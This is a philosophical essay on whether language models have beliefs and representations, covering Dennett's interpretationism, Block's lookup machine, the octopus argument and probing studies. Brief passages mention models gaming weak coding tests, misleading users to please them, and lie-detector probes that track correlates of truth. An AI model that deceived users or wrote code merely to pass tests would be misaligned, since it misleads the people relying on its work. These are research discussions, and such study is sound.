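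In David Lewis's version, we attribute to a person the beliefs they ought to have given their evidence, so we should interpret someone with misleading evidence as mistaken. Dennett similarly thinks that a false belief needs a special explanation, which will mostly consist of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe that there is a snake on a barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one.

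Charity can't simply mean making people right as often as possible, because then we could take the child who calls an aeroplane a bird to mean *bird or such an aeroplane*, and she would never be wrong. Lewis later added that interpreters should prefer natural categories to contrived ones like this. An interpretationist can also look at what else the child does. If she expects the aeroplane to flap its wings or land in a tree, the simplest reading is that she thinks it is a bird.

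### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. He argues this in reply to the worry that if belief depends on interpretation, it exists only in the interpreter's mind.

His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If each row repeats ten black dots and then ten white ones, a short rule describes the whole picture. If nine dots break the rule, you can list them as exceptions at about 10 bits each, and the rule and exceptions together still take far fewer than 900 bits. Beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour, and an occasional wrong prediction is like one of the exceptions.

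Dennett applies the idea to the Game of Life, the setting in which Flint posed his problem. Someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of cells on the grid. You could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells, or by working out which move is best. The second method takes far less computation, and it works because the pattern exists in the grid. This gives Flint a criterion that doesn't take "agent" as basic, though you would still have to find out which arrangements of cells stand for which moves. The length of that translation scheme must count as part of the description, because a long enough scheme could interpret any changing grid as a game of chess.

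Dennett argues that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person, predict her behaviour about equally well overall, and still disagree about an important decision. Each would dismiss as noise the behaviour that only the other predicted correctly, and there might be no fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. Davidson compared rival interpretations to Celsius and Fahrenheit, two scales for the same temperature, but Dennett thinks the differences can be more serious. If he is right, interpretationism has the uncomfortable consequence that there may sometimes be no answer to whether a system believed what it said.

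### Why the recorder has no beliefs

The orbiting rock is like the lectern, because physics already predicts its path and attributing beliefs about human affairs to it would add nothing. The same is true of the data recorder, the go-kart that bumps along the walls and saves its sensor data, because it behaves exactly like the kart that only bumps along the walls. Saying that it believes a right turn is coming would not improve your predictions of its movements, and would probably make them worse, since it doesn't slow down or steer. The kart with the camera does both, so attributing that belief to it helps you predict its movements.

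On this view, a chart has no beliefs because it does nothing. The crew who drew it did have beliefs, even though their ship sank before they could use it, because they would have steered by it given the chance. The crew with the wrong map steered confidently towards a sandbank, and the best reading of this is that they believed there was a channel there. Interpretationism therefore handles mistakes easily. It is less helpful with luck, because a sailor who trusts a dot placed on a map at random will act just like one who knows where the lost object is. Interpretationism is a theory of belief, and an account of knowledge would have to add something to exclude lucky guesses.

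### Do language models behave as if they had beliefs?

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the interpretationist idea experimentally. If a model has a degree of belief in a claim, one number should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions about that claim.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

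For each case, Smolin and Wilder gave the model sixteen separate prompts. Three asked how likely the thing was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, and twelve of these came in matched sets of three. For example, the instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% should lead to the same choice as a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise. A model with a belief of 30% should answer as follows:

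| Act if the probability is at least | Points won for each 1 risked | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Answer at a belief of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19 times | Yes |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times | Yes |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times | Yes |
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times | No |

The belief is a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which Smolin and Wilder inferred from the answers. For a yes-or-no prompt *j*, they assumed that

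logit Pr(yes) = *α*_j + *β*_j logit(*z*), with *β*_j > 0

where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The positive *β*_j means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model's stated probabilities fix the scale, because Smolin and Wilder assumed that on average they equal *z*. Such restrictions are essential. A single number with enough digits could encode all sixteen answers if any method of decoding were allowed, and it would then be only a record of what the model said.

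Smolin and Wilder fitted these relationships on some cases and tested them on others. In each test case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. They measured success mainly by concordance, how often the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

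They compared nine models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. For the highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the inferred belief explained 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed a published ranking of general capability. As *z* rose, the less capable models became only somewhat more likely to say yes, while the highly capable ones came closer to switching from no to yes at a definite threshold.

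A harder test was to predict answers when the fitting had left out the type of question, the domain, or both. Predictions for the best models remained very accurate, even when both were new. For weaker models they became significantly worse, so an observer would have to learn again how such a model behaves in each setting. Weaker models also treated equivalent questions differently, and often needed a stronger belief to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder tested for it.

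Adding a second hidden number barely improved the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

This is good evidence that capable models have something like degrees of belief in Dennett's sense, at least for one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. It isn't evidence of knowledge, because the scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and a model could be wrong about every patient and still score well.

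Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the sceptical side, describing the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. But Dennett held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in enough detail with this strategy is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". The disagreement is about whether successful prediction is enough for belief, so further prediction experiments could not settle it.

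### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block gives a counterexample to the idea that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every remark someone could type at the start of an hour-long conversation. They write a sensible reply to each, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bertha would give, then list every possible response to that reply, and so on until the hour is up. The machine just finds its place in this table and prints the stored reply. It would talk exactly as Aunt Bertha might, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

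Block's complaint is that the table does almost no processing, not that its processing is unfamiliar. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their brains processed information differently from ours. But the table is a pure record, and interpretationists who consider only behaviour must still credit it with all of Aunt Bertha's beliefs.

Block argues that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition fails if there could be a counterexample. This is his answer to the objection that the machine is impossible. He considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. With a hundred sentences in an hour, that gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

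In 1978, Dennett made a more interesting reply to an early version of the paper. He proposed that an intelligent system must give sensible answers without its resource needs growing exponentially. On Block's figures, each further remark could multiply the number of conversations by 10¹⁵, whereas a person doesn't need a bigger brain to talk for another minute. Like the list of all 900 dots in *Real Patterns*, the table doesn't use the pattern in what it stores.

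Block points out that anyone who replies this way accepts his point, because the reply adds a condition on how the system produces its behaviour. He seems to be right. The conversations have the same pattern whether they come from the table or from Aunt Bertha, and you could tell that the table doesn't compress them only by looking inside it. So behaviour alone can't make something a believer.

Behaviour can still be very strong evidence. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few for Block's table. If it can answer almost anything you ask, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This argument from storage is weaker for narrow tests. Smolin and Wilder's main experiment needed only 24,000 answers from each model, and a table of those would fit on a phone. Such a table is still implausible, because somebody would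 have had to anticipate their questions.

### Whose beliefs are they?

An actor playing Othello behaves as if he believes that Desdemona has been unfaithful. You could predict much of what he does on stage from that belief, but it belongs to the character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should think of language models as playing characters too. They give the example of a game of twenty questions in which a model's output states that it has thought of an object. If you rerun the final answer several times, you may get a different object each time, all consistent with the earlier replies, because no object had been fixed beforehand.

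We can learn what an actor believes from how he behaves when he stops performing. If the theatre catches fire, the man playing Othello will head for the exit and help the actress playing Desdemona escape. A comparable test is harder to find for a language model, since it may treat whatever we ask as part of its role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach to belief but warns that it is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. Changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

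*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and suggests two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so a model playing chess and the same model writing poetry are no more inconsistent than two different people. The other is that the model has a stable goal behind all its performances, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs a way to distinguish a model that misleads people from one that has no settled belief.

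Smolin and Wilder's results give some support to the first reply. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A belief inferred from one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after another, but a belief inferred from the same piece generally predicted them better. So a model's beliefs seem to come partly from its weights and partly from what it has already written in the conversation.

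These models weren't playing assigned characters, so the experiment doesn't show how much would persist if their role changed. To test this, one could ask a model to play a doctor in 1850 who thinks bad air causes cholera, then have it plan the water supply for a real town. If it insisted on clean water while still in character, that would suggest it had a belief of its own, distinct from the doctor's. If it ignored whether the water was clean, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that believed in germs but kept strictly to the character would do the same.

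## Can a network trained on text represent more than text?

During pretraining, a language model processes millions of sentences that mention coconuts but never encounters a coconut. This leaves open whether anything in the model can be about coconuts themselves, or whether it represents at most how people use the word.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued for this conclusion with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the signals. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said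 that in reply to similar messages. Then an angry bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

This hasn't held up as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that later models usually give plausible answers to such questions, so they consider a more capable octopus whose messages never make A suspicious. Many people would still say these messages mean nothing to the octopus, because it has only ever connected signals with other signals.

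An interpretationist would disagree, since the best way to predict the capable octopus's advice is to treat it as having beliefs about bears. Under success semantics, the answer depends on what the octopus wants. If it wants A to escape, its states are about whatever makes the advice work, which includes bears and sticks. If it only wants to send what B would have sent, its states may be about only B's messages. Covariation and selection history need a longer discussion.

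### A link through other speakers

The octopus does have a causal connection to coconuts, because the messages come from people who have seen them. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any, because we learned about it through a chain of people that leads back to someone who handled it. They regard a language model as another link in such chains.

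Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often talk about things that are absent, long gone, imaginary or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is near the speaker. A network state that covaries with the word may therefore hardly covary with the fruit.

This is a serious problem for passing facts, such as whether A has a coconut in her hand, but less so for lasting ones. If Poland had a different capital, a huge number of sentences would be different. A large collection of text therefore covaries with Poland's capital, even if some of the sentences come from novels or from people who are wrong. But the text covaries at least as closely with what people write about Poland's capital, which is a harder problem. An indirect link to the fact is enough to make a model's weights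 a record of it, but doesn't determine whether any state in the model is about Poland or only about sentences.

### Patterns that mirror patterns

Some philosophers hold that representation depends on structural correspondence, a kind of resemblance in which inner states can be paired with outer things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. The usual example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections that tend to make them active together. The pattern of connections therefore mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Several models of route planning propose that the rat's brain can activate this network while the rat stays still, and so find the shortest way to a goal.

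This idea suits language models because text can convey how things are related to a reader who has never encountered them. If enough sentences imply that Leeds is close to Bradford and far from Lisbon, a network could arrange its states for the three cities in the same way.

Structural correspondences are very easy to find, an objection the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Suppose you pair four jars in a row on a shelf with any four cities, and call one city "ahead" of another if its jar is further to the left. The cities then have the same order as the jars, because you defined their order to fit. Requiring a natural relation, such as being further north, doesn't help if you can still choose the pairing, because you can pair the leftmost jar with the northernmost city and carry on down the row.

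Newman's objection is weaker if you have to fix the pairing and both relations beforehand. The chance that ten jars already paired with ten cities stand in the cities' north-to-south order is 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. In a language model, the input fixes the pairing, because the state the model computes from the word "Tokyo" is paired with the city. Søgaard (2025) adds in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that the inner relation is fixed too, since researchers use a standard measure of the distance between two lists of activations.

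Even so, researchers can find matches by accident if they have enough places to look. With 4,000 activations per word, a linear probe could usually fit any coordinates for 4,000 cities, so the fit counts as evidence only if the probe also works on cities it wasn't trained on. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that chance matches become more common as networks grow. After correcting for this, Gröger and colleagues found that many of the similarities others had reported between large models disappeared, although some more local ones remained.

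Relations inside a system may match relations outside it, and not by accident, yet have no effect on what the system does. Williams borrows an example from Shea: neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might mirror some relation among things outside the brain. But no process in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing. Williams therefore requires that the system's processing respond to the inner relations, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the outer ones. The second requirement rules out a case in which distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between some asteroids. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its own patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches prey.

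### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have found many correspondences between language models and the world. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave colour words such as "violet" and "olive" to BERT and two similar models trained only on text. They compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional map of how colours look to people. The match was modest but closer than chance would explain.

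In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes that could estimate a landmark's location or an event's date from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia, two families of language models. Events were ordered by date along certain directions in the activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for spatial relations between objects, which a model encoded in a consistent geometric form. That study covered only a few relations and didn't look at movement or whether the model keeps track of objects over time.

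These results refute the idea that text contains too little information to recover such patterns. However, Williams points out a rival explanation, that the way people use "turquoise" and "navy" may itself mirror how the colours look. A model that represented only the use of colour words would then match the colours as a side effect. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) makes the related criticism that the tasks in these studies are too complex to show exactly which statistics produce the geometry.

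Interventions can at least show whether the model uses the pattern. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how models answer questions like "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the network adds a particular list of numbers to its activations, which changes its leading answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers added the same list while the model was processing other countries. It pushed the model towards "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The method often made the right capital more likely but not the final answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Still, it is evidence that the model's processing responds to a relation between its states, not just to each state separately.

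Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing whether success depends on the match. They used probes to find the directions for latitude and longitude in two models, then pushed a city's activations away from where the probe implied they should be. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the right place helped slightly.

Williams thinks this is the right kind of experiment but that it doesn't rule out the rival explanation, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare the real map with the statistics of place names. He suggests adjusting a model's match with the world separately from its match with the word statistics, which is possible wherever the facts and the statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. If bringing the model's states closer to the true list of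 capitals improved its performance more than bringing them closer to the word statistics did, the model would be relying on the match with the world.

### What each stage of training selects for

To run this test, you need to know what counts as good performance. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write next, because most people still write "Warsaw".

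Like Shea, Williams decides between the tasks by looking at what shaped the system. Pretraining rewards only likely continuations, so it doesn't discourage a false sentence if that is the most likely one. But people who rate a model's answers may judge them for honesty or accuracy, so their feedback can penalize a false answer for being false. By this reasoning, Chen and colleagues should have checked whether their models' answers became less probable as text rather than less accurate, because the models had only been pretrained.

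Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that feedback gives a model's states the function of tracking the world. As with Millikan's beavers, the states don't have to be especially reliable, as long as training kept them because they helped the model give true answers. The argument applies only to subjects that the feedback covered. If no rated answer drew on what a model had stored about the moons of Jupiter, feedback gave those states no new function.

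Human feedback raises the same problem as the doctors' labels on the chest scans. Raters can penalise only what they recognise as false, and they would still reward "Warsaw" on the day after the move to Kraków. Training may therefore favour states that track what raters believe. A defender could reply that raters' approval tends to follow the facts, especially when they check, and that this is why training rewarded tracking the facts.

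Another objection is that feedback is too small a part of training to matter so much. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* notes that models are already impressive before they receive any feedback. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, similarly holds that feedback mainly steers a model's outputs and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. This seems right, since the frog's states have content on most theories and the frog isn't very impressive. Feedback could also give an existing structure a new function, as later selection did with the penguin's wings.

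Søgaard presents a harder case. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good that feedback doesn't change any of its weights. The models before and after feedback are identical, yet only the second would refer to anything in the world. If people then copied both models many times, some copies would refer to things while other, identical copies would not. Søgaard considers this absurd. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that identical models can differ in content, as any theory that bases content on history must. This is less strange than it sounds, because a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. But the difference in content couldn't help anyone predict what either model would do.

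The contrast between the two stages may be too sharp. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ask whether language models could have beliefs at all. A summary of their paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, states the main point that a system may track the truth to achieve some other goal. Predicting text could be such a goal, since working out who committed the crime helps to predict the last line of a detective story.

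Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason to expect that a network trained on text can represent more than text, at least in some subjects. There are far more ways to describe the world than facts to describe. Suppose people state the capitals of 200 countries in 1,000 different ways each. Storing every sentence would take 200,000 entries, while storing the capitals and the sentence patterns separately would take only 1,200. Training a network of limited size should therefore favour internal states that represent what the sentences describe. Their clearest evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose activations track the state of the board. They are more cautious about ordinary text, which rarely follows such strict rules.

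The 200 entries could be about countries and their capitals or only about words, since a table that pairs the word "Poland" with the word "Warsaw" would save just as much storage. These possibilities differ most when a model has to predict what mistaken writers will say. Williams describes a model that predicts what someone with a poor grasp of geography would write by starting from the true capital and moving away from it. Such a model would represent the true capital even though its task was only to predict text.

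A pretrained model might represent the world, but it takes experiments to find out whether a particular one does. These experiments are difficult because true statements also tend to be likely ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many probes meant to detect truth instead track properties correlated with it, such as how likely a response is.

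### Are the outputs meaningless?

Even if a model's states are about the world, its sentences might not mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that a sentence has a literal meaning only if it is produced with certain intentions, and that language models don't have them.

The case for the first premise is strong. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention fixed what "bat" meant. Similarly, in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If nobody intended a particular reading, it is hard to see what could make it the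 right one. The paper extends the point to all words. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, so even an ordinary word has a definite meaning only once something settles which conventions apply.

This argument doesn't depend on the octopus's isolation. It would apply even if a model could refer to bats by relying on how other people use the word, because the model would still have to rely on one use of "bat" and not the other.

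The second premise is more doubtful. A model's activations for a word depend on its context. In Schüle's example, "play" gets one list of numbers in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". If a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, its activations may already differ depending on which kind of bat the story is about, and this may affect what it writes next. A state like this does at least part of what Sita's intention does. One could look for it by rerunning the model many times from the ambiguous sentence. If the story always continued with wings and never with cricket, even though the earlier text left both possible, something in the model probably determined which bat it was. If the continuations varied, as they did in the game of twenty questions, there may have been no fact about which bat the sentence described.

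Whether such a state is an intention depends on what else intentions require. But the argument is about what sentences mean, so a model could have inner states about bats and still fail to say anything about them. The paper accepts that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the model's outputs. We learn the temperature from a thermometer in much the same way, without supposing that it means anything by its reading.

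### Code, images and tools

Few of the leading models now learn from text alone, and Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that do. They also considered a model trained on all the Java code on a public website. They claimed that it couldn't learn to run programs, because the code doesn't show what happens when a computer runs it. But they admitted that some of the code consists of tests that state what a program should output for a given input, and that a learner able to recognise these would have "partial grounding".

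Developers can now also train a model by running the code it writes and rewarding it if the code passes tests. A common coding mistake is a likely continuation of text, but it lowers the score if it makes a test fail. The score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, which avoids the problem with raters. This training gives the model's states a function that involves something other than text, though only what happens in a computer. If the tests are poor, training favours code that passes them even if it doesn't work.

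Images have a more direct causal link to the world than text does, since a photograph of a coconut usually requires a coconut. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that images are enough. They discuss CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and argue that its training rewards only correct matching, with no further standard that involves the world. This seems too strict, given what they say about text. If tracking the world can be a means of predicting words, tracking dogs can surely be a means of matching pictures of dogs with captions.

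Søgaard thinks that separate training on text and images might be enough to connect them. If a text model and an image model arrange their states for dogs, cats and cars in similar patterns, researchers can match words to pictures by lining up the patterns, without any captions. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries this way from models of two languages, without any example translations. Bender and Koller had said that a model trained on text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect them, couldn't answer questions about a picture. Søgaard's evidence counts against that claim, though he grants that lining up the patterns connects words only with other representations of the world, not directly with the world.

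On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, connecting a language model to a robot doesn't by itself change what the model's states represent. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request into steps that a robot can carry out, such as finding a sponge and wiping up a spill. The model's states have the same content as before because the developers didn't adjust the model according to whether the robot succeeded. In RT-2, by contrast, developers trained the model itself to produce the robot's actions, which could give its states new functions.

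The same distinction applies to tools. When a model looks up today's forecast, its activations depend on today's weather, a dependence that old text could not provide. This largely removes Williams's difficulty about absent things, at least while the model is using the tool. But it doesn't change what training selected the model's states for, unless developers also train the model on the results of its tool use, such as whether a flight it tried to book was booked.

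## Does information count if the network never uses it?

If representing something only meant carrying information about it, a successful probe would be enough to show that a network represents it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* draws this connection between older theories of information and current research. Most other theories also require the system to use the information.

### Three criteria and a test for each

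In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding drew these criteria from conditions that many philosophers already accept, and offered them as components of a theory of representation, not as a full definition.

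To test whether a network's activations contain information about a property, you train a probe to predict the property from the activations and see whether it works on inputs it wasn't trained on. A low enough loss on those inputs guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between the activations and the property.

To test whether a network uses information about a property, you edit its activations so that they carry less of that information, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the network does worse. For example, BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If it relies on information about which nouns are singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the edit might also scramble BERT's information about which noun is the subject, which could have the same effect. Harding therefore requires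 researchers to train probes for other properties too, and to check that the edit barely changes their predictions.

Nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them, and includes only probes that the later layers could plausibly resemble. Harding treats an edit as removing the information only if it makes all of these probes less certain, though in practice researchers can check only a sample of them.

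You can test whether a network's state misrepresents its input by correcting that state. Suppose BERT wrongly rates "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and you suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. You edit the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original state misrepresented the word. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the reverse test, which induces a mistake by copying information about a property into the activations for an input without that property.

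Harding's test can find occasional mistakes but would probably miss one that the network makes every time. Probes learn from the true answers, so a probe trained on the faulty camera that always writes the next box number would learn to subtract one and would detect no error to correct.

### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the third criterion. Yetman takes four conditions to be together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether these conditions are necessary.

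Harding included misrepresentation partly to explain why networks fail. Yetman replies that a representation explains neither success nor failure by itself, because the result depends on how the system uses it. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they line it up the wrong way round. A driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do very well by staying on them. Yetman adds that knowledge can't be false, yet nobody would conclude from this that it isn't representational.

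I don't think these examples show that a state could represent something without being able to be wrong about it. The second driver's map is wrong about the side streets whether or not anyone drives down them. Similarly, someone who knows the shop is open has a belief that would have been false if the shop had closed early. The examples are a problem for Harding's test, though, because correcting the side streets on the map wouldn't help a driver who never uses them, so the test would not detect the mistake.

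*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also omits the criterion as redundant for its purposes. But without some account of error, it is harder to say what a state represents. The activation that responded to a hospital's tag on chest scans might meet all four of Yetman's conditions for representing the tag, and also for representing pneumonia. Yetman accepts that the conditions don't determine what a state represents and leaves that question to other theories.

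### What a successful probe leaves open

By 2019 researchers had trained probes to recover many grammatical properties from language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether these probes were finding grammar in the activations or learning it themselves. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

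| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest of these probes predicted nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on grammar is poor evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but it was more selective on the second. Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to identify.

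Random labels aren't a perfect control, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on them, although other tests suggested the probe learned little itself. It questions the assumption that activations can't contain the random labels. Each label depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word also determine its label.

Researchers still use control tasks, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a baseline for judging probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to two newer open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers patched in activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and used probes to predict which patches would work. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by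 detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the success and failure labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Even a selective probe may find information that the network doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. They then gave the networks sentences in both tenses and trained probes to identify the tense. For one typical network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. When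 the network had trained on the same number of ordinary sentences, the probe was right 82.9% of the time.

Much of this information came from the networks' starting lists of numbers for each word, which earlier training on other text had produced. When the networks started with random numbers instead, the two scores fell to about 63% and 64%, still better than guessing. A simpler experiment confirmed that networks can retain useless information. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the answer. Smaller networks retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

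In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT to test directly whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until linear probes could do no better than always giving the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words from its last layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time.

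| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Always giving the commonest answer | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where phrases start | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Where phrases end | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

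Probes could easily find where phrases started and ended, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, there was almost no correlation between how well a probe did and how much BERT's performance depended on the information. Six properties are far too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries are enough to show that a network does not always use the information a probe can find.

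These results don't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. In that experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting, whereas in its original training the word was hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word again, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal. Earlier layers may also have used the boundaries before the last layer received them. And the method removes only what linear probes can detect, so information encoded in a more complicated way might remain. A finding that a network doesn't use some information therefore applies only to the layer, task and encoding tested.

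### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello-GPT is probably the best-studied case of a network that passes all of these tests. Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", with no information about the board, the colours or the rules.

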